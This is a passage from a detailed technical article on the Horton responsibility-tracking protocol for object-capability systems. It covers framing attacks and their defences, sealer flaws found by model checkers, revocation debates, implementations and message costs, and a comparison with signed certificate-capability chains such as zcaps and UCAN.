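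Each log is also only as reliable as the party who keeps it. Bob can write false entries in his own log and mislead himself about whom to blame. Miller and colleagues accept this because they do not want Horton to provide non-repudiation, which is evidence that lets one party prove to an outsider what another party did. Carol's log can help her decide whom to suspend, but it would not prove to a court that Bob sent the spam.

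In the published code, the suggested place for Alice's log entry is after Carol returns the gift, and the place for Bob's is after he unwraps it. If Alice sent Bob a box he could not open, his code would stop with an error before the logging step. He would then have no entry for the faulty gift, though he might well want one when deciding whether to keep dealing with Alice.

The JavaScript version logs each message before processing it, so Alice's entry for "foo" comes first, followed by Carol's entry for the introduction and then Bob's entry for "foo". A failed attempt leaves a record up to the point where it failed.

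### Why the application objects need no change

A's code makes the same call, `b.foo(c)`, whether `b` and `c` are direct references or proxies. B's code uses its argument the same way whether it receives C or P3. In the JavaScript test, all three application objects consist of ordinary methods, and none mentions a Who, a proxy or a gift. Alice, Bob and Carol add Horton by changing which references they give those objects at the start.

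The match clause catches messages of any name, so Alice can use the same proxy code for a printer, a wiki page or a calendar. She also does not have to update the code when Bob adds a method to B.

For the substitution to work, the message B receives must mean the same to the application as the one A sent. The simplified code achieves this only for messages like the one in the example, which has one argument that is already a proxy and no return value. Miller and colleagues warn on the protocol's web page that this code needs many repairs for use in a realistic system. They also released complete implementations in E and Java.

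The JavaScript version accepts any number of arguments. It passes simple values such as numbers and text unchanged, because they carry no access. But if A creates a new object and tries to pass it to B, the proxy reports an error because the object has no stub yet. The same call would succeed with direct references. Alice would have to use a separate function to make a stub for the object and wrap it for Bob.

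Return values are a more serious gap. The JavaScript version passes back the result of B's method without wrapping it. If that result were one of Bob's other objects, A would get a direct reference to it and could use it without either party logging the messages. An application that relies on return values could run unmodified and appear to work while some of its messages went unlogged.

Comparing references might also reveal the difference. The simplified code creates a new S3 and P3 every time Alice passes C to Bob. If A passes C twice, B gets two different proxies and may treat them as references to different objects. Frederickson lists this as unfinished work in the Goblins version, which does not yet track the stubs it has already made for each party.

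These are limits of particular implementations, and a more complete one could handle new objects, return values and repeated introductions. The claim that Horton needs no changes to existing objects is true of the design, but anyone adopting one of the short versions should check what kinds of messages their application sends.

### First contact

Miller and colleagues divide the problem of building secure relationships into a base case and an inductive case, as in a proof by induction. The base case is the first connection between two parties, and the inductive case is the creation of a new connection from existing ones.

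Horton covers the inductive case, where Alice's connections to Bob and Carol are assumed to assign responsibility sensibly already, and the goal is to show that the new connection between Bob and Carol does too. Alice must not be able to use S3 in Bob's name, and Bob must not accept a stub from Alice as if it were Carol's. The wrapping and unwrapping are meant to ensure both.

If the argument holds, the new connection has the same form as the two old ones, with a proxy and a stub that are each labelled with the party at the other end. Bob can then use it to introduce Carol's object to somebody else. Miller and colleagues argue informally, reasoning through the code and the attacks they have in mind, and give no formal or machine-checked proof.

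Horton does not supply Alice's original references to S1 and S2. The May 2007 draft acknowledges that the protocol "contributes nothing to the issues of initial connectivity". Stefan and Mitchell list four ways an object can come to have a reference: it had the reference from the beginning, it created the object it refers to, it received the reference when its creator made it, or it received the reference in a message from an object that already had it. Horton governs messages between parties. Carol can create S3 and give it a reference to C without anyone else's help, because both objects are on her side.

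In the JavaScript test, one function creates all three parties and supplies the missing connections. Bob's code makes a stub for B, labels it with Alice's Who and wraps it for her. Alice's code unwraps it using Bob's Who and builds P1. Carol and Alice do the same for C. These steps reuse `wrap` and `unwrap`, but they work only because the test function has already given each party the right Who objects, which no such function does for strangers on a network.

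E offers a partial answer for programs on different machines. Stefan and Mitchell explain that an E program can convert a reference into a web-style address, which another E program can turn back into a working reference. Bob could email Alice such an address. This would give her a connection, but she would still need some reason to believe that the address came from Bob.

Verified identities remain useful here. A company could keep a directory that matches each employee to a Who object, so Alice could look Bob up before connecting to him. If she accepted an impostor's Who as Bob's, Horton would correctly track the impostor's actions under that Who, but Alice would blame Bob for them. She would also pass that Who to Carol when introducing the impostor as Bob, so Carol would create her stub for Bob with the wrong Who.

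## Why simpler versions let one party frame another

Horton needs two boxes and two functions to deliver a single stub. On the protocol's web page, Miller and colleagues explain why by starting with simpler versions and showing the attack each one allows. The attacks are forms of framing, which means causing one party to blame another for something the other did not do.

Alice is the attacker in each case. She introduces Bob and Carol, so she handles whatever Carol sends to Bob before the two have their own connection. She can also rewrite her own proxies however she likes.

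### No wrapping

In the simplest version, `wrap` and `unwrap` return whatever they receive. When Alice asks for Bob's introduction, Carol therefore returns S3 itself, the stub with Bob's Who on it. Alice should pass it to Bob, but she can keep a copy.

Suppose C is Carol's wiki page, and Alice uses S3 to fill it with spam. S3 attributes every message to Bob, whoever sends it. Carol's log records that Alice introduced Bob and that Bob then posted spam. Carol shuts off S3, but Alice loses no access because S2 still works. If Alice never passed S3 to Bob, Carol blames him for misusing access he didn't know he had.

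### One sealed box

Carol could instead seal S3 with Bob's Who, so that only BeBob can open the box. In code, `wrap` becomes `whoBob.seal(s3)` and `unwrap` becomes `beBob.unseal(gift)`. Alice can carry the box but cannot use the S3 inside it, so she can no longer frame Bob this way.

Anyone can seal a box for Bob, so Alice can write a fake stub, seal it with Bob's Who and send it to him with Carol's Who attached. Bob's code opens the box without an error, builds a proxy around the fake stub and labels the proxy with Carol's Who. If the fake stub loses Bob's data, he blames Carol. She may never have heard of him, and nothing in her log would explain his complaint.

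Alice could make the fake harder to detect by forwarding most of Bob's messages to Carol through S2 and changing only a few of the answers. Bob would then see a service that behaves like Carol's and occasionally fails. Alice could also read everything he sent.

### Why the second box stops both attacks

In the full protocol, Bob puts his function `fill` in a box sealed for Carol and passes the box to her function `provide`. He accepts a stub only if somebody passes it to `fill`.

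Alice needs S3 to frame Bob. Carol's code gives S3 only to the function inside the box passed to `provide`. Alice could put her own function in such a box, because Carol's Who is public, but she cannot call `provide` because she lacks BeBob, which is needed to open the gift.

To frame Carol, Alice needs to pass a fake stub to `fill`. Even if she sends Bob a `provide` of her own, she cannot open the box containing `fill` without BeCarol.

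Alice might also lie about who made a genuine gift by forwarding Carol's gift to Bob with her own Who attached. Bob then seals `fill` for Alice and gives the box to Carol's `provide`, which cannot open it, so neither Alice nor Bob gets S3.

A successful exchange shows Bob that the stub came from Carol, but not what the stub leads to. Alice could tell him he is getting Carol's backup service but instead give him access to a temporary folder that Carol empties every night. Even though Horton would label everything correctly, Bob might blame Carol when his files disappeared. To avoid this, he would have to ask Carol what the object was for.

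### Taking the blame on purpose

Alice can still make Bob and Carol blame her instead of each other. Miller and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", because it lets Alice delegate authority while keeping full responsibility. A contractor might want this when a subcontractor does some of the work but the client should bring every complaint to the contractor. Forbidding this would also be hard, since Alice can always relay Bob's requests as her own.

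The web page lists two techniques, "Alice frames Alice poorly" and "Alice frames Alice well", and marks both "not ready yet". The first puts Bob and Carol in direct contact while both still blame Alice. Miller and colleagues use it to show that tracking responsibility is separate from carrying messages between machines. They say the technique has problems but do not list them. The second technique avoids those problems, but a simple distributed implementation of it leaves Alice between Bob and Carol.

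The published protocol code allows a technique that fits each description. In the first, Alice wraps S2 as a gift from herself to Bob. Bob then builds a proxy labeled with Alice's Who. His messages go straight to S2, and Carol logs them as Alice's.

This has three drawbacks. Alice takes the blame for requests she has no record of. Carol cannot shut Bob out without shutting Alice out too, because Alice and Bob share S2. Bob also cannot introduce Dave to C in the usual way. Bob's proxy names Alice, but S2 belongs to Carol, so Dave would seal his `fill` function for Alice and Carol's code could not open the box.

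For the second technique, Alice can treat her proxy P2 as one of her own objects and make a new stub for it, labeled with Bob's Who. The `encodeFor` function in tvcutsem's JavaScript version can already build such a stub. Bob's messages then go through Alice's stub and P2 to S2. Alice can log them, and can cut Bob off while keeping her own access. Bob can introduce Dave normally, because the stub belongs to the party named in his proxy. But Bob loses access whenever Alice's computer is offline, and she can read or change what he sends.

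### A gift addressed to Alice

The 2007 paper does not discuss what happens if Alice asks Carol for a gift addressed to Alice herself, but readers can work it out from the code.

Alice sends S2 the message `intro(whoAlice)`. Carol creates a new stub, S4, with Alice's Who on it, and seals a `provide` function for Alice. Alice opens the gift. She now has a genuine `provide` from Carol, which she lacked when she tried to frame Carol with a fake. She can use it as follows:

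1. Alice seals this `provide` for Bob and sends it to him, naming Carol as the giver.
2. Bob opens the gift and gives `provide` a box containing `fill`, sealed for Carol.
3. Carol's code opens the box and calls `fill` with S4.
4. Bob builds a proxy that leads to S4 and labels it with Carol's Who.

Alice could also keep `provide` and send Bob a function that passes his box on to it. The result would be the same.

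S4 really does belong to Carol, so Bob has not been fooled about the service. Carol will attribute Bob's requests to Alice, and if Bob uses S4 to introduce Dave, Carol will log that introduction as Alice's too. Alice arranged this herself, so she has taken on extra blame but has not framed anyone else.

Carol's log would contain an odd entry in which Alice asks Carol to accept Alice. Carol could refuse such requests, but Alice could still make herself responsible for Bob by giving him S2.

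| What Bob receives | Whom Carol blames for Bob's requests | Whom Bob blames for bad service | Do messages pass through Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, through a normal introduction | Bob | Carol | No |
| S2, in a gift from Alice | Alice | Alice | No |
| Alice's own stub, which forwards to P2 | Alice | Alice | Yes |
| S4, which Carol made for Alice | Alice | Carol | No |

### A forged Who

These defences assume that sealers work properly. Bob also has to know that he is using a real sealer, because he receives Carol's Who from Alice. Neither the code in the 2007 paper nor the JavaScript version checks that the sealer is real. Both allow the following attack, which neither source describes.

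Alice asks Carol to introduce Bob and receives a genuine gift for him. She sends Bob the gift with a forged Who, an object she wrote herself. When Bob's code calls this object to seal `fill`, the object instead returns a box in which Alice has sealed her own function using Carol's real Who.

Bob's code gives the box to `provide`. Carol's code opens it and calls Alice's function with S3. Alice now holds the stub that carries Bob's Who, so she can frame him just as she could without the wrapping. Her function can also pass S3 to Bob's `fill`, so his connection works and he notices nothing wrong.

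Bob can prevent this by checking the Who before using it. If he already knows Carol, he can compare it with the Who he has for her. Otherwise, the software that creates sealers could keep a private list of the ones it has made and let Bob check whether the Who is one of them. Anyone adapting the short versions of the code should include this check.

### Trusting one's own records

Horton also relies on each party to run its own side properly. If Bob's software leaks S3, Carol will blame him for what other people do with it.

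Carol could also harm Bob by showing other people a false log. Horton makes it hard for Alice to plant an entry against Bob in Carol's log, but Carol can invent one herself. In the 2025 discussion that Shapiro started, Mark Miller wrote that Horton already supports auditing if the auditor is willing to believe each party's records. An auditor who suspects Carol of lying would need other evidence.

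### When Bob might be Alice

Even an accurate log entry can mislead Carol if Bob is a pseudonym of Alice's. If Carol blamed only Bob for his spam, Alice could invent another party and send more spam under that name. Carol therefore needs independent evidence about Bob before she stops blaming Alice for his actions. Likewise, Bob should hold Alice responsible for bad service from Carol until he knows that Alice didn't invent her.

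Miller and colleagues concluded in their May 2007 draft that the first framing attack would not matter without such evidence. If Alice used S3 to post spam, Carol would see Bob's Who in her log but would still blame Alice.

That is true only while Carol lacks evidence that Bob is a real and independent person. If she got that evidence a month later, she would find a month of spam under his name in her log and blame him for it, though Alice sent all of it. So the gift has to be secure from the first introduction, even if Carol doesn't yet trust the label on the stub.

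According to the draft, Bob and Carol could blame each other once they knew each other independently of Alice. In the published version, Miller and colleagues instead require each to know that the other is independent of Alice. This is a better test because Carol might have dealt with Bob's Who for years, without any introduction from Alice, and still not know that Alice controls it.

A company directory that lists Alice and Bob as different employees, with a Who for each, could provide the evidence. It would not rule out a conspiracy, because Bob could be a real person who posts spam as a favour to Alice and accepts the suspension. But Carol has a record of introductions, so she can stop accepting Alice's if several people Alice introduced turn out to be spammers.

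### Testing sealers with a model checker

Stefan and Mitchell used the model checker Murϕ to test the kind of device Horton depends on. They represented each object by its current state, the references it held and its behaviour. The objects sent messages through a shared buffer, which held one message at a time to model a sequential program and two to four to model a distributed system, so that several operations could overlap.

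The model checker searched for cases where the unsealer returned the contents of a box to someone who had supplied a different box. It found none in the sequential version of the sealer with a shared storage slot, but in the distributed version it found the fake-box attack in a sequence of ten messages. The attack took negligible time when Stefan and Mitchell ran it with separate processes.

Murray had found the attack in 2008 with a different model checker, in *Analysing Object-Capability Security*. He noted that the result applied only to this way of building a sealer, so safe sealers might still be possible in concurrent systems.

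A sealer with this flaw would break Horton, although neither study examined the protocol. Suppose Carol's unsealer is opening Bob's box, which has just written `fill` to the slot. Alice has sealed her own function with Carol's public Who. If she triggers her box before the unsealer reads the slot, her function replaces `fill`. Carol's code then gives S3 to Alice, who can use it to frame Bob.

Stefan and Mitchell's repair would prevent this, because Carol's unsealer would detect that the contents came from Alice's box and reject them. Alice could still make Bob's introduction fail, but she would not get S3. The model checker found no attack on the repaired sealer.

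A second flaw can occur even when only one operation runs at a time. An attacker gives the unsealer a fake box. When the unsealer calls the fake, the fake calls the unsealer again with a real box. The second call succeeds but leaves the contents in the slot. The first call then finds them and returns them as if they had come from the fake. *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (Murray, 2010) showed that a model checker could find this flaw automatically.

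David Wagner discovered this flaw in the published specification of a programming language. An expert had written the code, and none of its readers noticed the problem for months. The fix is to clear the slot after reading it as well as before. Stefan and Mitchell's check should also work, because the slot would refer to the real box and not the fake.

Neither flaw should affect the JavaScript version or Horton in full E, which has built-in sealers. But the JavaScript version's private table of boxes does not protect against a forged Who, because the forged object never uses the table.

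### No formal analysis of the whole protocol

Nobody appears to have published a formal analysis of Horton itself. In the 2025 discussion, Miller called its logic for assigning responsibility "sound" but did not cite a proof.

The closest work verifies some of the techniques that Horton uses. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) uses the proof assistant Coq to verify sealers, revocable forwarders and membranes. A membrane is a forwarder that also wraps every reference passing through it, much as Horton's proxies replace the references in a message. These proofs are stronger evidence than a search of a small model, but proving that real sealers work would not stop Bob from using a forged one.

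Murray's method suggests a way to check the whole protocol. He modelled in detail the objects that enforce a security rule and let all the others do anything they could. In a model of Horton, Bob and Carol would run the published code, while Alice could send any object she had or could create, including a forged Who. The model checker would search for a state in which Alice could send messages to S3, or in which Bob had a proxy that named Carol but led to a stub she hadn't made.

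Horton would be harder to model than a sealer because it creates a new stub at every introduction. Stefan and Mitchell's model had a fixed set of objects, although they described how to extend it with a supply of unused ones. Murray's thesis instead uses one object in the model to represent many in the real system. It also shows how to extend some results from a small model to systems of any size.

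## Longer chains, revocation and working implementations

Bob's new connection to Carol has the same form as Alice's, so he can use it to introduce someone else to her. Suppose Bob's object B holds a reference to Dave's object D. B executes `d.bar(c)`, which passes Carol's object C to Dave.

### Bob introduces Dave

Bob now does what Alice did earlier. His proxy for D sends S3 the message `intro(whoDave)`, and Carol makes a new stub, S6, labelled with Dave's Who. Dave uses the gift that Bob delivers to collect S6, and the new path is D→P6→S6→C.

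S6 leads straight to C and does not depend on S3. If Dave sends C a message named "hi", it passes through neither Bob's system nor Alice's. The logs then contain these entries, including the earlier ones about C:

| Party | Entries |
|---|---|
| Carol | Alice asked her to accept Bob; Bob asked her to perform "hi"; Bob asked her to accept Dave; Dave asked her to perform "hi" |
| Bob | He asked Carol to perform "hi"; he asked Dave to perform "bar" |
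| Dave | Bob asked him to perform "bar"; he asked Carol to perform "hi" |
| Alice | Nothing since she asked Bob to perform "foo" |

Carol can trace Dave's access back to Bob and Bob's back to Alice, but Alice cannot learn from her own log that Dave exists. Carol may still suspect that Bob and Dave are both Alice under other names. Alice could then lose her access because of spam from someone she has never heard of, and she would have only Carol's word for what happened.

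In their May 2007 draft, Miller and colleagues wrote that Horton "makes the full chain of responsibility available", which they said ACL systems do not. The published paper omits this sentence without explanation. The claim is true of Carol's log only if she records enough. Like S3, S6 does not show who made the introduction, so she must log the introducer at the time. She should also log which stub the request came through. If Alice and Erin have each introduced Bob to C, Carol has two stubs with Bob's Who on them. If she logged only that Bob introduced Dave, her log would not show whether Dave's access goes back to Alice or to Erin.

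The chain also includes only people whom somebody chose to introduce. If Bob relays Dave's requests as his own, Carol's record stops at Bob.

Even so, this partly answers a complaint that Frantz replied to in 2015. Another participant had argued that capability systems make it hard to find out who could have read a file, because people are bad at following chains of relationships, and Frantz recommended Horton. If Carol keeps a list of her working stubs for C, she can read the Whos on them much as a security officer reads an ACL. Neither list would include someone who gets the file through another person.

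### Three kinds of misbehaviour

In the 2025 discussion that Shapiro started, Miller listed three cases in which Horton assigns responsibility for misbehaviour. The caller might misbehave, which he believed was the only case most people think about. The party receiving the call might also misbehave, and either of them might hold the introducer responsible for what the other did.

If Dave, the caller, fills Carol's wiki page with spam, she can blame him because his messages arrive through S6. If the page keeps losing Dave's edits, he can blame Carol, the party he called, because his proxy carries her Who. In both cases, Bob may have to answer for introducing them. Carol might stop accepting people Bob recommends, and Dave might stop trusting services Bob recommends.

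In a 2019 talk, Miller used Uber as an everyday example of an introducer, according to authority-delegation-garden-patch's summary, *Miller (2019) Architectures of Robust Openness*. He had been willing to get into a stranger's car that morning because Uber had told him and the driver enough for each to check that the other was the person Uber meant to introduce.

Carol's log entry for an introduction identifies the introducer, but Dave's proxy identifies only Carol. If Dave wants a record that he met Carol through Bob, he must log it when the gift arrives. The published code allows this because Dave's stub has both Bob's Who and Carol's at that point.

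Miller added that responsibility for introductions is recursive. Carol might blame Bob for introducing Dave, then blame Alice for introducing someone with such poor judgement. An introduction is also a call, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other call. Bob might ask Carol to accept a known spammer, or Carol might return a gift that doesn't work. Horton supplies the names in each case and leaves Carol to decide how much blame to pass up the chain.

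### Cutting off Bob

The code in the 2007 paper includes no mechanism for disabling a stub, but it marks the lines where each party can add its own checks. Carol could keep a list of suspended Whos and make every stub check it before delivering a message or accepting an introduction. Adding Bob's Who to the list would disable S3 and all his other stubs at once, while Alice's stub, S2, would keep working.

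Carol's stubs are in her own system, so she can revoke access even when she has lost contact with everyone else. Matt Rice, a participant in a 2026 online discussion, pointed out that revocation across a network can fail because the order to revoke never arrives. He suggested making access expire unless the person who granted it keeps renewing it. Horton avoids the problem for Carol but not for Alice. Alice has no control over S3 and would have to ask Carol to shut it off. If Alice wants to cut Bob off herself, she must give him a stub of her own and relay his messages.

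Shutting off S3 leaves Dave connected, because S6 leads directly to C. Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether Carol should cut him off too. The discussion began when Karp (2026), in *Delegation technologies*, asked capability designers to suggest systems to consider for delegation to AI agents. Karp argued that revoking a grant must also revoke everything further down the chain, because otherwise the system is vulnerable to sock puppets, which are false identities that one person controls. Bob could introduce "Dave" to Carol, post his spam, lose his own access and keep posting as Dave.

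Rob Meijer described a different approach he had used. When somebody revoked Bob's access, the grants Bob had made to others survived, and the person who had cut Bob off decided what to do with them. Karp replied that this person rarely knows who received the later grants, so it is hard to do anything except revoke them all. He accepted that Meijer's approach made sense in some cases.

With Horton, Carol knows who received the later grants because she made Dave's stub herself. She can leave him connected if she has evidence that he is independent of Bob, and otherwise cut him off along with Bob. She doesn't have this choice if Bob gave Dave a forwarder, since all Dave's messages would then reach her through S3.

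### Selective and full revocation in Endo

A related disagreement concerns Endo, a system for running object-capability programs in JavaScript across several machines. Its user interface, the Familiar, was still in progress in early 2026. Miller wrote that he and Kris Kowal, who also works on Endo, both wanted the Familiar to offer transitive revocation, which revokes access that has spread from one party to another. Kowal emphasised full revocation, and Miller selective revocation. Miller granted that full revocation arguably had a simpler and more intuitive interface. He expected the Familiar to offer full revocation soon and selective revocation much later.

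Kowal thought they would soon get both full and selective revocation. He explained that Familiar users give petnames to the references they hold. Deleting one petname may not end the access, because other names may keep the same reference alive. A user would instead open a list of all the paths that keep the reference alive, then press "delete all" for full revocation or remove individual links for selective revocation.

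Kowal was describing paths on one user's machine, but the difference also matters for Carol. Suppose Alice introduces Dave to C as well, so that he has one stub through Bob and another through Alice. With full revocation, Carol removes both. With selective revocation, she can remove only the one that came through Bob and respect Alice's separate decision to trust Dave. Selective revocation seems fairer to Dave and Alice, but Carol has to understand who introduced whom to do it correctly.

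Miller named Horton and SCoopFS (Simple Cooperative File Sharing) as precedents for selective revocation. SCoopFS came from HP Labs, and *Not One Click for Security* (Karp, Stiegler and Close, 2009) presented it as evidence that security need not make software harder to use. People could share files with each other or between their own machines. The software authenticated servers, checked what each person was allowed to do and encrypted the files without showing the user any of these steps. It inferred what the user wanted to permit from the ordinary steps of choosing what to share.

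In March 2026, in another discussion that Karp (2026) had started with *Comparing capability systems*, Miller listed SCoopFS, the Familiar and an earlier system called CapDesk as interfaces in which selective transitive revocation is the default. According to authority-delegation-garden-patch, SCoopFS also resembled Horton in its record-keeping, in that each party had a separate log and there was no way to settle a dispute if two logs conflicted.

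Horton is a weaker precedent than SCoopFS, at least in its published form. The 2007 paper explains how Carol can cut off Bob without affecting Alice, but doesn't discuss the people Bob has introduced. To revoke selectively along a chain, Carol would have to record which stub each new stub came from.

### Implementations in E, Java and Scala

The May 2007 draft mentioned a complete implementation in Java, and the published version added one in the E language. Miller and colleagues split the E code on their web page into stages that readers can run. An early stage lets messages carry any number of arguments, and the last combines all the extensions into the full protocol.

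E's match clause lets the same proxy code serve every kind of object. In a statically typed language such as Java or Scala, however, the compiler checks before the program runs that an object has the methods its type declares, so a proxy for B must have all of B's methods.

A programmer who publishes as Terse Systems added Horton to a Scala library of capability tools in 2018. The accompanying documentation, Terse Systems' *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)*, includes the code and the log from the same "foo" and "hi" example that the JavaScript version uses. The log has six entries:

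| Whose log | Entry | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | She is asking Bob to perform "foo" | P1 receives A's call |
| Carol's | Alice is asking her to meet Bob | P1 requests a stub for Bob |
| Bob's | Alice is asking him to perform "foo" | S1 receives the message |
| Bob's | He is asking Carol to perform "hi" | P3 receives B's call |
| Carol's | Bob is asking her to meet Carol | P3 passes itself as an argument |
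| Carol's | Bob is asking her to perform "hi" | S3 receives the message |

In the fifth entry, a shortcut in the code makes Bob appear to introduce Carol to herself. The `deliver` method in this version always expects one capability as an argument, but "hi" has none, so the proxy supplies itself. Horton then treats the proxy like any other capability and requests a new stub from Carol, who makes it for herself because she is the message's recipient.

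This is harmless in a demonstration, but it would clutter a real log. Every "hi" would add a meaningless introduction, which Carol would have to filter out before tracing who had introduced whom. The entries also contain only names, so two stubs that Bob had received from different people would look the same.

Static typing adds work for programmers, who must write a "proxy maker" for each type of object that parties share. The proxy maker has its own version of every method, which logs the call and passes the method's name to the stub as text. If Bob adds a method to B, programmers must update the proxy maker too.

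The stub then uses reflection, which lets a running program look up a method by name and call it. The compiler cannot check a name stored only as text, so if a programmer writes "fooo" in the proxy maker, the program will compile and then fail when A makes the call. The Scala version therefore needs the extra code that static typing requires but loses some of the protection it usually provides.

A statically typed implementation could avoid some of the hand-written proxy code by using Java's Proxy feature, which creates proxy objects while a program is running. The Scala version still benefits from static types, because the compiler can tell a gift containing access to a B from one containing access to a C.

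Terse Systems' release announcement, *Responsibility Tracking in Ocaps*, mentions a friend who looked at Horton and said that his head hurt and he was tasting metal. Part of the difficulty is in the protocol, but a programmer who only uses the library sees little of it because most of the logic is in one class that represents a party.

### The number of messages

Horton also requires more communication when one party gives another a new capability. Suppose A calls a method on B with *k* capabilities as arguments. Without Horton, Alice's machine sends Bob's machine one message containing *k* references.

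The cost with Horton can be worked out from the published code under a few assumptions. Each capability belongs to a third party on another machine, and Bob needs a new stub for each. Sealing and unsealing happen locally. The count leaves out the final reply to A, along with any messages that the underlying network system needs in order to move references between machines. For each capability:

1. Alice asks its owner for an introduction.
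2. The owner returns a gift.
3. Bob calls `provide`, which sends his sealed box to the owner.
4. The owner calls `fill`, which sends Bob the stub.

Alice also sends Bob one `deliver` message containing all the gifts. The total is:

messages = 4*k* + 1

This comes to 5 messages for one capability, 9 for two and 41 for ten. The simplified code also waits for `fill` and `provide` to finish before it continues. If each sends back an empty reply to signal this, the total rises to 6*k* + 1.

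The delay need not grow as fast as the number of messages. Alice can request all the introductions at once, and Bob can collect all the stubs at once. The call then takes as long as five messages sent one after another, however many capabilities it includes.

Horton adds these messages only when somebody passes on a capability. Once Bob has his stub, a simple request to C takes one message, the same as without Horton, plus an entry in each party's log. If Alice introduces Bob once and he then makes 100 such requests, the total is 105 messages instead of 101. (The Scala shortcut would spoil this if the parties were on different machines. Each "hi" would take three messages, because Bob would have to request and receive a gift before sending it.)

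A forwarder takes fewer messages to set up than Horton, but more for each request. If Alice relays Bob's requests, each one takes two messages, one from Bob to Alice and one from Alice to Carol. For *n* requests, the total is 2*n* + 1 messages with a forwarder and *n* + 5 with Horton, so Horton needs fewer once Bob has made more than four requests. The difference grows with the length of the chain. If Bob also relayed requests for Dave, each of Dave's requests would take three messages, compared with one in Horton.

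Horton also requires Carol to be online whenever Alice introduces someone to C, which message counts don't reflect. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that Petmail and SPKI could delegate without involving Carol, and they suggested that future work bring this ability to object-capabilities. Signed delegation chains already let Alice delegate while Carol is offline.

### Who has used Horton

The documented uses of Horton are mostly demonstrations. The Scala library, the short JavaScript version and Frederickson's unfinished version for Goblins came after the E and Java versions. None of these is evidence that an organisation has relied on Horton to run a service. The programmer who wrote the Scala library said the protocol was not well known outside the object-capability community.

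In September 2019, Miller tried to reach a wider audience with a keynote, "Architectures of Robust Openness", at a Prague conference about ActivityPub, a standard that lets independently run social-network servers exchange posts (*List of Speakers, September 7th & 8th 2019*, 2019). In Agoric's official description of the talk, which has the same title, Horton is a "whodunnit" layer that lets people form new connections without exposing themselves to runaway abuse.

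The audience had good reason to be interested. The operator of a centralised social network can ban an abuser everywhere, but in a network of independent servers, each server has to decide whom to block. Horton's separate logs and stubs support that kind of decision.

Miller also explained why he preferred to build accountability on top of capabilities. Systems from the 1970s and 1980s allowed an action only if both a capability and an access list permitted it, as Karger's design did. According to authority-delegation-garden-patch, Miller said that combining the two gave "the worst of both worlds".

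The talk left two obstacles to adoption unresolved. Miller did not explain how to add capabilities to ActivityPub's existing servers, and Horton does not handle strangers whom nobody has introduced, though a social network needs to let them in. For first contact, Miller favoured charging a small fee per message to discourage spam and compensate the recipient, but he did not present a finished system.

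More recently, the group for which Karp was collecting candidate systems has been writing a specification for delegation to, by and between AI agents. In March 2026, Karp reported that its members had decided to use capabilities. Although he had helped invent Horton, he expected them to choose zcaps, a kind of certificate capability. A certificate capability is a signed document that grants access to the holder of a named key.

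## The case for signed delegation chains, and whether they assign the same blame

Alice can create a certificate capability on her own computer and email it to Bob without contacting Carol, because certificates rely on digital signatures. Alice signs the certificate with her secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The certificate names Bob's public key as the one receiving the permission. Bob can then use his own secret key to sign another certificate that grants some or all of that permission to someone else's key, and attach the earlier certificate to prove he has the right to do so.

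Alan Karp, who helped invent Horton, argues that a chain of such certificates already shows whom to hold responsible, so people who use certificates do not need Horton. His co-inventor Mark Miller has asked him for a case in which certificates give a result that differs from Horton's and is not clearly worse.

### Karp's example

Karp described his scheme in September 2025, in the discussion Shapiro had started. Each certificate should contain a name for the recipient that means something to the person granting access, and should grant that access to a public key that appears in no other certificate.

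In his example, Alice creates a service and lets Bob use it, and Bob lets Dave use it. (Karp calls the service Carol, but it is a program that belongs to Alice. Alice therefore has the role that Carol has in the Horton example.) If the service stores files, the certificates might look like this:

| Certificate | Who signs it | Key that receives access | Name written in it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
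| Root | Alice | K1, Alice's | "me" | read, edit, delete |
| Alice to Bob | Alice, with K1's secret key | K2, Bob's | "Bob" | read, edit |
| Bob to Dave | Bob, with K2's secret key | K3, Dave's | "Dave" | edit |

When Dave wants to edit a file, he sends the request with all three certificates and signs it with K3's secret key. Alice's verifier, the program that decides whether to allow requests, then walks the chain:

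1. It confirms that the chain starts with Alice's own root certificate.
2. It checks the signature on each later certificate against the public key in the certificate before it.
3. It checks that no certificate grants more than the one before it. Here, {edit} ⊆ {read, edit} ⊆ {read, edit, delete}.
4. It checks that every certificate is still in force.
5. It checks the signature on the request against K3.

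If Dave wrecks a file, Alice finds Bob's name on the certificate she signed and holds Bob responsible. Bob must then deal with Dave. Alice does not need to know Dave or understand Bob's name for him, which could be "contractor 7". In a similar example from Bucci and colleagues, Alice tells Bob which of his delegations the request came through, so that he knows whom to hold responsible in turn.

Complaints about the service go in the other direction. If the service corrupts Dave's work, he needs to know who gave him access to it. Because he uses K3 only for this access, he can work out that it came from Bob. He tells Bob, who can work out from K2 that his own access came from Alice.

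In an email to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, Karp (2020) had already recommended a new pair of keys for every capability. He treated names as optional information for audits. For example, his employer might put his employee number in a capability he uses with another company's service, although the number would mean nothing to that company. He warned that a verifier should not use these names to decide whether to allow a request, because this could bring back the confused deputy problem. Sometimes the delegator does not know who the recipient is, for example when selling access.

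### SPKI, zcap-ld and UCAN

Karp credits certificate capabilities to SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), which Carl Ellison and others described in an internet engineering document in September 1999. SPKI lets a delegator mark a certificate "do not delegate". In his 2020 email, Karp called this option "worse than useless". Bob can still share his secret key with Dave, and the chain then shows only Bob.

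Two newer systems are zcap-ld, which uses certificates called zcaps, and UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network). *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a working-group draft to which Karp contributed, treats both as versions of the same model.

A zcap grants access to a web address. The holder can narrow that access by extending the address, allowing fewer actions or choosing an earlier expiry date. Each request must include every delegated certificate in the chain, so the verifier does not have to fetch any of them. A UCAN certificate instead grants a command and any longer command that begins with it, so permission for `/crud` covers `/crud/read`. A UCAN certificate can refer to earlier certificates by a fingerprint of their contents, in which case the verifier may need to find them.

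These differences matter little for blame, because every link has a signature in both systems, and neither system has a standard way to record whether a key belongs to a person, a company or a program.

### Seven aspects of sharing

Karp judges delegation systems by a list from Marc Stiegler, who also worked at HP Labs. The list covers what people rely on when they share things in the physical world, such as giving a car key to a valet. Stiegler used the term "rich sharing", and according to *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012), he built a system called PubShare to demonstrate it. His list originally had six aspects. In the 2026 discussion of delegation technologies, Karp added a seventh, revocation, which he said Stiegler had forgotten.

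Bucci and colleagues give the seven aspects, which signed chains and Horton meet in different ways:

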